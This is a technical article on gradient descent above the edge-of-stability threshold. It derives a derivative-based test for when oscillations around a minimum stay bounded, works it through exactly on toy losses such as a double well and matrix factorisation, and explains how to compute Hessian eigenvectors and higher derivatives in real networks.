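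Because α is negative on f₊, gradient descent can also diverge below the threshold, where the minimum is still stable. An unstable period-2 orbit lies at a distance of √((2 − η)/η) from the minimum, and gradient descent diverges from any starting point farther out. At η = 1.9 that distance is about 0.229, so gradient descent converges from 0.2 and diverges from 0.25. As η approaches 2, the range of starting points that converge shrinks to zero, as in the subcritical case above.

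On f₋ the stable orbit lies at a distance of √((η − 2)/η) from the minimum. At η = 2.1 this distance is 0.218, as before, and the formula for the width gives 0.224. Mulayoff and Stich also ran f₋ with much larger step sizes. The iterates went from a period-2 orbit to orbits with longer periods and then to chaos, where they never settle into a repeating pattern and tiny differences between starting points grow quickly. Above η = 4 the iterates diverged.

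### A double well worked in full

The function f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² has two minima, at 1 and −1, with a hump between them. It is lopsided around each minimum, so the third derivative matters. At x = 1 the derivatives are f'' = 2, f''' = 6 and f'''' = 6, which gives

α = 3 × 36 − 2 × 6 = 96

and a threshold of η = 1. The positive fourth derivative would make the oscillation unstable by itself, but the third derivative outweighs it by 108 to 12.

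At exactly η = 1, the iterates converge, but very slowly. Each pair of steps reduces the distance to the minimum by about 16 times the cube of that distance, so an iterate that starts 0.1 away is still about 0.008 away after 1,000 steps.

For larger η, the formula for the width becomes η ≈ 1 + 4a². At η = 1.01 it predicts an oscillation about 0.05 either side of the minimum. The exact orbit is available for comparison, because the update is a cubic, x → (1 + η)x − ηx³. Let the orbit consist of x₋ and x₊, each of which maps to the other. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

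x₋ + x₊ = √(1 + 3/η) and x₋x₊ = 1/η

so that, as Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, writes it,

x± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

At η = 1.01 the two points are about 0.947 and 1.046. Half the gap between them is 0.0498, very close to the prediction. Their midpoint is 0.9963, on the flatter side of the minimum. Litman describes the same drift for period-2 orbits in general, where the centre moves away from the critical point as the orbit widens. The second-order term of a single step gives a predicted shift of −f'''a²/(2f''), which is −0.00375 here, and the actual shift is −0.0037.

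Whether the orbit attracts nearby iterates depends on its multiplier, the factor by which two steps scale a small deviation. This is the product of the map's slopes at the two points. The slope is 1 + η − 3ηx², and the formulas for the sum and product of the points give x₋² + x₊² = 1 + 1/η. Therefore

multiplier = (1 + η)² − 3(1 + η)² + 9 = 9 − 2(1 + η)²

At η = 1 the multiplier is 1. At η = 1.01 it is 0.92, so two steps remove 8% of a deviation, in line with the general estimate of 4δ. The multiplier reaches zero near η = 1.121, where convergence to the orbit is fastest, and −1 at η = √5 − 1, or about 1.236. The orbit is attracting for all step sizes between 1 and 1.236.

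The curvatures at the two points also show, in one dimension, how sharpness can stay near 2/η. At η = 1.01, 2/η is 1.98, while the second derivative is 1.69 at x₋ and 2.28 at x₊. Hofmann proves that the two curvatures lie on either side of 2/η on this orbit at any step size above 1. Every other step, the iterate is at a point that is too sharp for the step size, and the flatter point in between offsets the excess sharpness.

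Beyond 1.236 the period-2 orbit becomes unstable in the same way that the minimum did, and an orbit of period 4 replaces it. That orbit gives way to one of period 8, and so on, at step sizes that lie closer and closer together. Hofmann gives the whole sequence, for starting points near x = 1:

| Step size η | Behaviour of gradient descent |
|---|---|
| up to 0.828 | converges, and the loss falls at every step |
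| 0.828 to 1 | converges, but the loss can rise along the way from some starts |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two points |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | settles into orbits of period 4, 8, 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | chaotic within one well, interrupted by ranges with periodic orbits |
| 1.598 to 2 | can cross between the wells, with chaos and periodic ranges |
| above 2 | typically escapes to infinity |

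*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same sequence in its own two-well example. The minimum loses stability at η = 1, and chaotic iterates hop between the wells near η = 1.6.

Singer's theorem applies here because Hofmann shows that the Schwarzian derivative of this map is negative wherever the slope is non-zero. The map has two critical points, at ±√((1 + η)/(3η)), and iterating from these two points is enough to find every attracting orbit.

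After a change of scale and sign, the update on the double well with step size η is the update on f₋ with step size η + 2. Both belong to a family of cubic maps that, as Hofmann points out, was already well understood in dynamical systems. The limit at 2 for the double well therefore corresponds to the divergence above 4 that Mulayoff and Stich found. The correspondence also shows that the first orbit on f₋ attracts until η = 3, where it splits into two asymmetric orbits that mirror each other. The periods of these orbits start doubling at about 3.236.

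### Limits on distance and step size

The sign of α comes from derivatives at a single point and a single step size. Chen and Bruna describe their Theorem 1 as a local result for this reason, and Gan calls the analysis in *Product-Stability* "inherently local". Neither theorem gives a simple figure for how close the starting point must be or how far above the threshold the step size can go.

A positive α does not prevent gradient descent from diverging when it starts far from the minimum. On f₋, the loss falls without limit beyond x = ±1, and gradient descent started at 1.1 diverges at every step size. For the double well, Chen and Bruna proved a stronger result by using the whole function. They showed that for step sizes between 1 and about 1.121, gradient descent from almost any point between 0 and 1 converges to the period-2 orbit. Their upper limit is the step size where the orbit's multiplier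 is zero, but the orbit still attracts nearby points up to a step size of 1.236.

A negative α means that the iterates leave the immediate neighbourhood of the minimum, but the loss further out may still keep them bounded. For example, subtracting a sixth-order term from f₊ gives ½x² + ¼x⁴ − ⅔x⁶. The derivatives at the minimum are unchanged up to the fourth, so α is still −6. At η = 2.1, gradient descent from 0.1 moves outwards and settles into a stable oscillation between about 0.54 and −0.54. The orbits that a positive α predicts grow from zero width as η rises above 2, whereas this oscillation has an amplitude of about 0.5 as soon as η passes 2.

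A stable orbit can exist away from a minimum that is itself stable. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) studied a standard linear classifier on data that no linear boundary through the origin can classify perfectly. The loss is convex and, when the input features are linearly independent, has a single minimum. In one dimension, they proved that gradient descent converges from any start if the step size η is at most 1/λ, where λ is the curvature at the minimum. For every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, they could construct a dataset on which gradient descent converges from some starts and ends in a repeating cycle from others. In higher dimensions, this can also happen below 1/λ. These datasets were constructed, and on two real datasets, with 1,024 random starts for each step size, they saw no clear cycle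 below 2/λ.

At learning rates above 2/λ, they found the familiar period doubling and chaos, and the outcome could again depend on the initial weights. On a synthetic set of twelve points with η = 35, a run from large initial weights settled into a cycle of period 2 and a run from small ones settled into a cycle of period 8, although the derivatives at the minimum are the same for both runs.

The size of α does not indicate how far the step size can rise above the threshold before the first orbit becomes unstable. The double well has α = 96, and its orbit stays stable until η is about 24% above the threshold. For f₋, α is 6, but the orbit stays stable until η is 50% above. Changing the units of the loss or of distance would change both values of α but neither percentage. Predicting where period doubling begins requires knowing the shape of the loss over the whole width of the orbit, which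 the second, third and fourth derivatives at the minimum describe only approximately.

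## Carrying out the test: minimum, eigenvector and derivatives

The formula for α takes one line of code. The work lies in finding the three derivatives it needs, which have to come from the right loss, at the right point and in the right direction. In outline:

```
choose one training loss L and keep its data and settings fixed
θ ← point where the loss is level along its sharpest direction
v ← random vector of length 1
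repeat
    w ← H v                       (Hessian-vector product at θ)
    λ ← v · w                     (estimate of the eigenvalue)
    r ← length of (w − λ v)       (zero for an exact eigenvector)
    v ← w / length of w
until r / (λ − λ₂) is small
if λ < 0: stop, because θ is not a minimum
define f(t) = L(θ + t v)
d1, d2, d3, d4 ← first four derivatives of f at t = 0
if |d1| / d2 is not small: move θ by −(d1/d2) v and find v again
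α ← 3·d3² − d2·d4
report the sign of α and an estimate of its error
```

Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. A second run of the same loop finds it if the code removes the vector's component along v after each product.

### Keeping the loss fixed

Every step must use the function that gradient descent minimises, on the same data. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) measures sharpness on a fixed set of validation batches. Fixing the batches is essential, because a new batch at each iteration would change the Hessian during the search for its leading eigenvector. Validation data are fine for comparing the sharpness of several models, but the slice test needs the training loss, because gradient descent does not minimise the validation loss, which generally has its minima elsewhere.

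Running the test on a subset of the training data saves time. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports that using 30 times more data hardly changed the spectrum for the language model Pythia-160M. This suggests that a subset may be enough to estimate λ_max, but it is little evidence about α, which also depends on the eigenvector and the higher derivatives. A minimum of the full loss is also not exactly a minimum of the subset's loss, so the slice may have a slope there.

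If training uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the loss should include the matching penalty, ½γ‖θ‖². The penalty adds γ to f'' and leaves f''' and f'''' unchanged. Equivalently, Kalra and colleagues derive that with weight decay γ, gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness of the loss without the penalty exceeds 2/η − γ.

Batch normalisation and dropout behave differently in training and in use. Batch normalisation rescales signals with the mean and spread of the current batch during training, but with stored averages afterwards. The two modes give different losses and Hessians, and the test should use the training mode. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the loss changes between evaluations. If it varies by 0.001, a fourth derivative from finite differences with a spacing of 0.1 has an error of about 84. Using the same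 random choices throughout removes the noise, but the result then describes only one of the many losses used in training. Switching dropout off also changes the loss, and the point where training settled may not be a minimum of the new loss.

### Reaching the bottom of the slice

The direct way to reach a minimum is to continue training with a smaller step. On a quadratic, a single step with η = 1/λ_max removes the displacement along v, so a few steps are usually enough to reach the valley floor. Reaching a minimum takes far longer, because along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller than λ_max, each step removes only 0.1% of the displacement. Reducing that displacement a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps.

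The network changes during those steps. Cohen and colleagues found that when the step size falls, the sharpness climbs towards the new, higher value of 2/η, so the final minimum may be sharper than the valley where the original swings took place. The value of α at that minimum is still valid, but it predicts behaviour just above that minimum's own threshold, and the original run may have behaved differently.

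The cross-entropy loss has no minimum to reach when a classifier can separate its training data perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Gan notes that for logistic regression the minimiser is then at infinity, where the sharpness vanishes. A squared loss or a penalty on the weights avoids this.

Chen and Bruna instead use a stand-in that is available at any step of training. From the current parameters θ, they search along the segment that the next gradient step would cover and take the lowest point:

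θ̃ = θ − c* η ∇L(θ), where c* is the value of c between 0 and 1 that minimises L(θ − c η ∇L(θ))

On a quadratic with the gradient along v, the loss is lowest at c = 1/(ηλ_max). At the edge of stability, this point is about halfway along the step, and the search finds it. If ηλ_max is below 1, the step is too short to reach the minimum, so the search stops at c = 1, where the loss is still decreasing.

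At the line-search minimum, the loss has zero slope along the gradient, but it has zero slope along v only if the two directions coincide. Chen and Bruna found them closely aligned while their networks were beyond the edge of stability. Even then, the loss usually slopes in other directions, so the point is not a minimum of the full loss. The theorems about orbits around a minimum therefore do not strictly apply there, and α describes only the current part of a valley that the network is still moving along.

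A leftover slope along v can also change the sign of α. On f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴, where α is −6 at the minimum, the same formula evaluated at another point x gives

α(x) = 90x² − 6

This is positive once x is more than about 0.258 from the minimum. At x = 0.3 the formula gives 2.1, which wrongly predicts a stable oscillation. The error tends to go in this direction because, in any symmetric valley whose derivatives beyond the fourth are negligible, moving off the bottom raises α by (5/2)(f'''')² times the squared distance. The ratio |f'|/f'' estimates the distance to the bottom. On f₊ at x = 0.3 this ratio is 0.26, which is far too large to ignore.

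### Hessian-vector products

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, which would fill four terabytes in single precision. Finding v only requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which can be done without storing the matrix.

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* uses the standard method, double backpropagation:

Hv = ∇(∇L(θ) · v)

The code computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to all the parameters while holding v fixed. Entry i of the result is the sum of ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ times vⱼ over all j, so the result is the Hessian times v. This takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. Another method applies forward differentiation to the gradient calculation. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024) gives short code for it in JAX, a Python library for numerical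 computing.

Both methods need second derivatives of every operation in the network. Many large language models use Flash Attention, a fast implementation of the attention layer, and Kalra and colleagues point out that such code typically lacks them. Finite differences need only gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε)

The spacing ε must be neither too large nor too small. The truncation error, which comes from ignoring higher derivatives, grows as ε². The rounding error grows as 1/ε, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal gradients. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* estimates the best spacing as 0.001 to 0.01 in single precision and about 0.1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Smaller spacings worked better in its experiments on Pythia-160M. The outlying eigenvalues stood out clearly between 0.0001 and 0.001,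 but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Trying several spacings is therefore safer than relying on these estimates.

The weights need at least single precision during this calculation. If v is spread evenly over 160 million parameters, a displacement of 0.1 along it changes each weight by about 0.000008. A weight of 0.02 in bfloat16 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding would erase the displacement.

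### Finding the leading eigenvector

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by H, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each product multiplies the component along the i-th eigenvector by λᵢ, so the component along the second eigenvector shrinks relative to the one along v by a factor of λ₂/λ₁. If this ratio is 0.5, thirty iterations reduce the error by a factor of about a billion. If it is 0.95, thirty iterations leave 0.95³⁰ = 0.21 of the original error, and reducing the error to 0.001 of its original size takes about 135 iterations.

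Gan's code uses thirty iterations from a random start. That may have been enough for the network it was used on, which learned to tell two classes apart. Lowell's experiments, described earlier, suggest that such a network has one outlying eigenvalue, well above the rest. A network trained on ten classes can have nine outlying eigenvalues, and the gap between the largest two may be much smaller, so thirty iterations may not be enough.

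The eigenvalue estimate converges much faster than the eigenvector estimate, so a steady eigenvalue is a poor sign that the vector is accurate. Let φ be the angle between the current vector and the true eigenvector v. The error in f'' is proportional to φ², because the curvature is greatest along v. The errors in f''' and f'''' are proportional to φ. If w is the unit direction of the error, f''' changes by about 3φ times the mixed third derivative, taken twice along v and once along w.

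A small example shows how much this can matter. The loss

L(x, y) = ½x² + 0.475y² + 0.2x³ − x²y + 0.05x⁴

has a minimum at the origin with eigenvalues 1 and 0.95, and v points along the x axis. On that slice f'' = 1, f''' = 1.2 and f'''' = 1.2, so α = 3.12. Thirty power iterations from a vector with equal components in x and y end about 12 degrees away from v. There f'' is 0.998, which is correct to 0.2%, but f''' has fallen to −0.08 and α is −1.07. The calculation therefore predicts that gradient descent will leave a minimum around which it can in fact oscillate stably.

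The residual, the length of Hv − λv, is a better guide to the accuracy of v than the eigenvalue, but it also understates the error when the gap λ₁ − λ₂ is small. In this example the residual is only 0.01, but dividing it by the gap gives 0.21, which is close to the actual angle in radians between v and the leading eigenvector. The pseudocode therefore also requires λ₂.

If the two leading eigenvalues are too close for power iteration to separate in a practical number of iterations, it returns a mixture of their eigenvectors that depends on the starting vector. One can then compute α for several directions in the plane the eigenvectors span. If the sign of α changes between directions, the slice test has no clear answer. The exact condition of Mulayoff and Stich also assumes a single leading eigenvector.

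Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. H has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, so a negative result means that training has not finished or has reached a saddle. To find the largest positive eigenvalue in that case, one can add a multiple of the identity matrix to H. If the eigenvalues include 100, 80 and −120, adding 120 to all of them makes 220 the largest and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. However, convergence is slower because the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest rises from 0.8 to 0.91.

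The Lanczos method uses the same products more efficiently. Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, whereas Lanczos builds a set of perpendicular vectors q₁, q₂, … and projects H onto them, which gives a small matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the weights for combining the q vectors into approximate eigenvectors of H. When λ₂/λ₁ is 0.95 and the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the standard error bound gives about 18 products for the thousandfold reduction that takes power iteration 135. Lanczos also approximates the lowest eigenvalues, so the same run reveals a saddle.

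Rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less perpendicular, and the method then returns extra copies, called ghost eigenvalues, of eigenvalues it has already found. A ghost of λ₁ looks like a second eigenvalue almost equal to the first. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this, but requires storing them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a single vector takes 28 gigabytes in single precision, and 18 vectors take about 500. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* reports that storing the vectors in bfloat16, which halves the memory, barely changed the spectrum as long as the scalar arithmetic stayed in single precision.

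### How large a network can be

Researchers disagree about how feasible it is to compute Hessian eigenvalues for large language models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes computing the true Hessian spectrum of billion-parameter models as infeasible. It instead estimates their sharpness by perturbing the weights, and checks the estimate on a model with 14 million parameters, where it closely follows the true value. Kalra and colleagues warn that eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations and may not converge, and that most studies have therefore stayed near 10 million parameters. Their substitute needs only five or six loss evaluations per training step.

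*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* shows that Hessian-vector products are practical for large models. Its method splits the model across many processors, each of which shifts its own share of the parameters by εv, so a product takes about as much computation as two gradients. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one product on a thousandth of the dataset took 24 seconds. At that speed, 135 power iterations would take 54 minutes and 18 Lanczos steps about seven minutes. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the run used only ten Lanczos iterations and did not reorthogonalize the vectors. That can show the rough shape of a spectrum, but computing the third derivative requires a more accurate eigenvector.

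Substitutes for the full Hessian that take less computation don't provide v. Some optimisers ignore the interactions between layers, which replaces the Hessian with a separate block for each layer. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* compared this approximation with the full Hessian by multiplying each by random vectors. On a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error in the product averaged 94% of the product's length. On a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two products were on average almost perpendicular. The comparison didn't test leading eigenvectors, but errors this large make the approximation a poor way to find one.

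### Four derivatives along a line

Once v is fixed, the slice is a function of one number. Its derivatives can be computed by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each operation in the program, or estimated from the loss at several points.

The simplest way to use automatic differentiation is to nest it. The inner product of v with the gradient gives f'. Differentiating that number with respect to the parameters and taking the inner product with v again gives f'', and two more rounds give f''' and f''''. Gan's PyTorch code starts this way. After finding v, it recomputes Hv and records the calculation so that it can differentiate the result. The code also solves a linear system with the Hessian, which is necessary only for the exact condition. According to a JuliaCon poster, the computation required for simple nesting grows exponentially with the order of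 the derivative. Four orders are manageable on a small network. Chen and Bruna reduced their image data to 2,000 pictures with 79 inputs each to make the higher derivatives easier to compute.

Taylor-mode differentiation avoids the nesting. It replaces every number in the calculation with the first few coefficients of a polynomial in t, starting from θ + tv, and applies each operation to whole polynomials. For the double well f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² at x = 1 + t, the steps are:

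- Squaring x gives 1 + 2t + t².
- Subtracting 1 gives 2t + t².
- Squaring again gives 4t² + 4t³ + t⁴.
- Dividing by 4 gives t² + t³ + ¼t⁴.

Multiplying the coefficients of t², t³ and t⁴ by 2, 6 and 24 gives f'' = 2, f''' = 6 and f'''' = 6, as before. A single forward pass computes all the derivatives, carrying five numbers where an ordinary pass carries one. The amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the order of the highest derivative.

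*Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) explains that the first input coefficient is the direction and all higher ones are zero, because the path is straight. In JAX, calling the function jet with v followed by three zeros gives the four derivatives of the slice. Its developers ask users to contribute missing rules, so some network operations may not work. PyTorch has a similar package, torch-jet. Its developers describe it as a research prototype that covers a limited set of operations, and they recommend checking results against PyTorch's own differentiation.

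It is easy to confuse derivatives with polynomial coefficients. If a₂, a₃ and a₄ are the coefficients of t², t³ and t⁴, then

α = 12(9a₃² − 4a₂a₄)

Putting the coefficients straight into 3a₃² − a₂a₄ gives the wrong sign whenever a₂a₄ is between 2.25 and 3 times a₃². Running the code on the double well, where α should be 96, reveals this mistake.

Finite differences need only values of the loss. For the fourth derivative, the usual formula takes five points with spacing h:

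f'''' ≈ [f(−2h) − 4f(−h) + 6f(0) − 4f(h) + f(2h)] / h⁴

The truncation error is about h²/6 times the sixth derivative. If each loss value has an independent rounding error of size u, the formula combines them into about √70·u/h⁴, or 8.4u/h⁴. For a function whose values and derivatives are all around 1, the total error is smallest when

h⁶ = 12√70·u

In double precision, u is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the best spacing is about 0.005, with an error of a few millionths. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the best spacing is about 0.13, with an error of about 0.005. Reducing the spacing to h = 0.01 in single precision raises the rounding error to about 50, on a derivative whose true value is 1.

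These spacings scale with the width of the valley, so if the loss changes shape over a distance of 0.02, they should be fifty times smaller. The computed loss of a real network is also less accurate than its number format allows, because rounding errors build up over many operations. With an error of 0.00001 in the loss, the best spacing rises to 0.32 and the error in f'''' to about 0.025.

Combining the two approaches works much better. Automatic differentiation gives the curvature f''(t) = vᵀH(θ + tv)v from one Hessian-vector product. Three of these are enough:

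f''' ≈ [f''(h) − f''(−h)] / (2h)

f'''' ≈ [f''(h) − 2f''(0) + f''(−h)] / h²

In single precision, the best spacing for the fourth derivative is now about 0.036, and the error is about 0.0002, roughly twenty times smaller than with the five-point formula. The method doesn't require the software to compute third or fourth derivatives.

A polynomial fit can use more points, which averages out some of the noise. Fitting a quartic to exactly five evenly spaced points gives the same fourth derivative as the formula above. Fitting it to many points between −w and w still shifts f'''' by about w²/22 times the sixth derivative, close to the truncation error of the five-point formula over the same range. Adding t⁵ and t⁶ terms removes this shift but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

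### The sign of α and its margin

Changing the units of t or of the loss changes the size of α but not its sign, so v doesn't need to have length 1 when only the sign matters. Reversing v doesn't change α either, because it only flips the sign of f''', which the formula squares.

α is a difference between two terms, so its sign is less reliable when the terms are close. A relative error of e in f''' changes the first term by a fraction of about 2e. For the double well, the terms are 108 and 12, and a 5% error in f''' changes α by about 11, so it stays far above zero. If the terms were 108 and 100, the same error could reverse the sign. Chen and Bruna found a few slightly negative values of α in their networks, all outside the edge of stability, and suggested that errors in the fourth derivative might be the cause. Publishing both terms with their estimated errors would let readers judge such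 cases.

Several failures leave a recognisable trace in the results:

| What appears | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts agree on f'' but not on f''' | v has not converged, or two eigenvalues are nearly equal | More iterations, or Lanczos |
| f'' on the slice differs from the eigenvalue | The two steps used different data, modes or precision | Use one loss function for both |
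| The loss at t = 0 changes between calls | Dropout is active, or the batches change | Fix the random choices and the data |
| α changes sign after moving θ by −(f'/f'')v | The point was not at the bottom | Repeat the move until α settles |
| f'''' jumps about as h shrinks | Rounding error | Larger h, or double precision |
| f'''' drifts steadily as h grows | Truncation error | Smaller h, or automatic differentiation |

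### ReLU kinks

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The output has a kink where the input crosses zero. Between kinks, a squared loss along the slice is exactly a polynomial, and automatic differentiation returns the derivatives of the piece containing the point where they are evaluated. These derivatives don't describe the loss on the next piece, even if gradient descent lands there at every other step.

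Derivatives at the minimum are not always enough to predict whether gradient descent will stay bounded, as an example with one parameter t and two training examples shows. The first example has output t and target 0, and the second has output max(0, 1 + t) and target 1. The loss is f(t) = ¼[t² + (max(0, 1 + t) − 1)²], which equals ½t² for t above −1. At the minimum f'' = 1, and f''' and f'''' are zero, so α is also zero, as on a quadratic. Gradient descent with η = 2.1 would diverge on a true quadratic. Here the distance from the minimum grows by a tenth at each step only until an iterate falls below −1. The second example then has no gradient, so the next step lands within about 0.06 of the minimum, and the growth starts again. The iterates therefore stay between −1.21 and 1.1.

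The loss of a network with many units and examples has many small kinks, which together can act like a smooth change in curvature. Suppose the loss is the average of ½max(0, t − c)² over 1,000 examples, with the values of c spread evenly from −1 to 1. As t increases from −1 to 1, more examples become active, and the curvature rises steadily from 0 to 1. Over any distance that covers many kinks, the third derivative is effectively 0.5, but automatic differentiation gives zero everywhere between kinks.

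For smooth functions, *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* proves that the ordinary second difference of the loss equals a weighted average of the curvature over the interval it spans, with the most weight at the centre. If the interval contains a kink, where the slope jumps, the second difference also includes the jump. The three-point method based on f'' detects changes in curvature between pieces but misses jumps in slope, so differences of the loss itself are safer here.

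The spacing h should then match the expected width of the oscillation, so that the estimate reflects the kinks that gradient descent crosses. A smaller spacing can make the estimate less accurate. If the slope jumps at the centre, halving h multiplies the jump's contribution to the estimate of f'''' by eight. It helps to count the units that switch on or off between the two ends of the oscillation. If none do, the pointwise derivatives can be trusted, but if many do, a fit over the whole width is more informative. This problem affects only Chen and Bruna's ReLU networks, because Gan's test network used tanh units, which have derivatives of every order.

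## Models where the slice can be worked out by hand

Some losses are simple enough for α to have an exact formula. These losses give exact values to check code against, and they show which features of a model make the slice test pass. For several of them, researchers have also worked out what gradient descent does away from the slice, so the test's prediction can be compared with the real behaviour.

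### Squared loss and the angle between two vectors

Take the loss L = ½|r|², where r is the vector of residuals, the gaps between the network's outputs and their targets. It has one entry for each output on each training example. Suppose the network fits its data perfectly at the minimum, so that r = 0 there. Along a slice, r depends on t. Differentiating ½r·r four times and then setting r = 0 gives

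f'' = |r'|², f''' = 3 r'·r'', f'''' = 3|r''|² + 4 r'·r'''

and therefore

α = 27(r'·r'')² − |r'|²(3|r''|² + 4 r'·r''')

Here r' holds the speed at which each output changes along the slice, and r'' holds the change in that speed. If r''' = 0, the formula reduces to

α = 3|r'|²|r''|²(9cos²φ − 1)

where φ is the angle between r' and r''. As long as r'' is not zero, the test passes exactly when the cosine is larger than 1/3 in size.

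The part of r'' parallel to r' helps stability because it makes the outputs change faster on one side of the minimum than on the other, making the loss lopsided. The part perpendicular to r' hurts stability because it only adds to the fourth derivative, which steepens the loss on both sides.

For a model with one parameter t and two training examples, whose residuals are t + ½ct² and ½t², the result of the test depends on c. At the minimum t = 0, f'' = 1, the cosine is c/√(1 + c²), and α = 24c² − 3. The test fails at c = 0.3, where α = −0.84, and passes at c = 0.4, where α = 0.84.

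With a single output, r' and r'' are just numbers, so the cosine is 1 or −1. Even with a non-zero third derivative, the formula is short:

α = 4r'²(6r''² − r'r''')

α is positive when r'r''' < 6r''², the condition in Chen and Bruna's Proposition 1. Sine, exponential, sigmoid and tanh functions all satisfy it. For example, when a single tanh unit fits a target T between −1 and 1, α = 8(1 − T²)⁴(1 + 9T²), which is always positive. A model with a single output can still violate the condition. The function x + x³ with target 0 has r' = 1, r'' = 0 and r''' = 6, so α = −24.

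Chen and Bruna also claim that if two functions satisfy the condition, so does one applied to the other, but this is false as stated. Both p(x) = x − x² + 3x³ and q(y) = y + y² + 3y³ satisfy the condition at zero, with α = 24 for a target of 0. But the quadratic terms cancel in q(p(x)), which begins x + 4x³ and has α = −96. The rule holds if q is increasing and the second derivatives of p and q don't have opposite signs.

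The test is much easier to fail with many outputs. If r' and r'' pointed in unrelated directions, their cosine would typically be about 1/√n for n residuals, or 0.03 for a thousand. A model that passes with r''' = 0 therefore needs some structure that relates r'' to r', which multiplying weights together provides.

### A product of two weights

The two-weight network from earlier, with loss L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)², has its minima on the curve xy = 1. With s = x² + y², the Hessian there has eigenvalues s and 0, and the leading eigenvector is (y, x)/√s. Along it the residual is

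xy − 1 = √s t + t²/s

with x and y on the left standing for the moving weights. So r' = √s and r'' = 2/s, which gives

λ_max = s and α = 96/s

At (1, 1), the threshold is η = 1, and α is 48. At (2, ½), the threshold is η = 0.47, and α is 22.6. The test passes at every minimum, however sharp it is.

On the diagonal x = y, each weight follows the same update as in the double well ¼(x² − 1)², so the slice through (1, 1) predicts the right orbit. At η = 1.01 the width formula gives 0.071 along the slice, or 0.05 in each weight, as before.

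At (2, ½), the slice correctly predicts that the oscillation stays bounded, but it misses the drift along the curve of minima that ends it. With η = 0.48, slightly above the threshold, the formula predicts a permanent oscillation reaching about 0.31 either side of the minimum. But each step also multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)², so the weights become a little more equal with every swing. At a minimum, the sharpness s satisfies s² = (x² − y²)² + 4, so the nearby minima become less sharp as the imbalance shrinks. From a small starting displacement, the swings reach only about a tenth of the predicted width before the sharpness drops below 2/η = 4.17. They then die out, and gradient descent converges to a minimum with sharpness of about 4.09.

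Above η = 1, no such escape exists, because even the flattest minimum, (1, 1), is too sharp. Chen and Bruna prove that for η between 1 and 1.5 the difference between the weights, y − x, shrinks to zero, provided both weights stay positive. Each step multiplies this difference by 1 + η(xy − 1). On the double well's orbit, the product of two successive factors is 3 − 2η, so at η = 1.01 two steps shrink a small difference by 2%. For η up to about 1.121, they also prove that the weights converge to that orbit. In simulations, the difference fell sharply and the weights settled into a cycle, with period 2 at η = 1.05 and period 4 at η = 1.25.

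The same mechanism appears in a small nonlinear network. Chen and Bruna study one ReLU unit, with output weight v and input weights w, that learns to copy another ReLU unit. The loss is averaged over inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. Once w points in the same direction as the other unit's input weights, moving along the leading eigenvector scales every output by the same factor, so r' and r'' are parallel. For step sizes up to 10% above the threshold at the flattest minimum, and from small starting weights, they prove that the unit learns the direction while v and the length of w enter the two-weight orbit.

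### Matrix factorisation

Replacing the two weights with matrices gives a two-layer linear network with loss L = ½|XY − C|², where C is a target matrix and |·|² is the sum of squared entries. Chen and Bruna show in Theorem 6 that, under mild assumptions, the slice test passes at any minimum with XY = C. The cosine rule gives a short proof.

Move X by tP and Y by tQ, with |P|² + |Q|² = 1. The residual matrix is then

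t(PY + XQ) + t²PQ

so r' = PY + XQ, r'' = 2PQ and r''' = 0. Let σ_X and σ_Y be the largest singular values of X and Y, the greatest factors by which they stretch a vector. The length of r' is at most σ_Y|P| + σ_X|Q|, which is at most √S, where S = σ_X² + σ_Y². The leading eigenvector reaches this limit, so the sharpness is S. If a and u are the unit vectors with Xa = σ_X u, and b and w those with bᵀY = σ_Y wᵀ, it is

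P = σ_Y ubᵀ/√S, Q = σ_X awᵀ/√S

Substituting these gives r' = √S uwᵀ and r'' = 2σ_Xσ_Y(a·b) uwᵀ/S. Both are multiples of the same matrix, so the cosine is 1 or −1, and

α = 96 σ_X²σ_Y²(a·b)²/(σ_X² + σ_Y²)

For single numbers with product 1, this again equals 96/s. The theorem assumes that each largest singular value is unique and that a·b is not zero. If a·b is zero, the slice is an exact parabola and α = 0.

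Passing everywhere doesn't prevent divergence. For a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, the largest being σ₁² and σ₂², the flattest minima have sharpness 2σ₁². Chen and Bruna report that gradient descent can converge to a period-2 orbit, in which only the largest component oscillates, when ησ₁² is between 1 and 1.121 and

η(σ₁² + σ₂²) < 2

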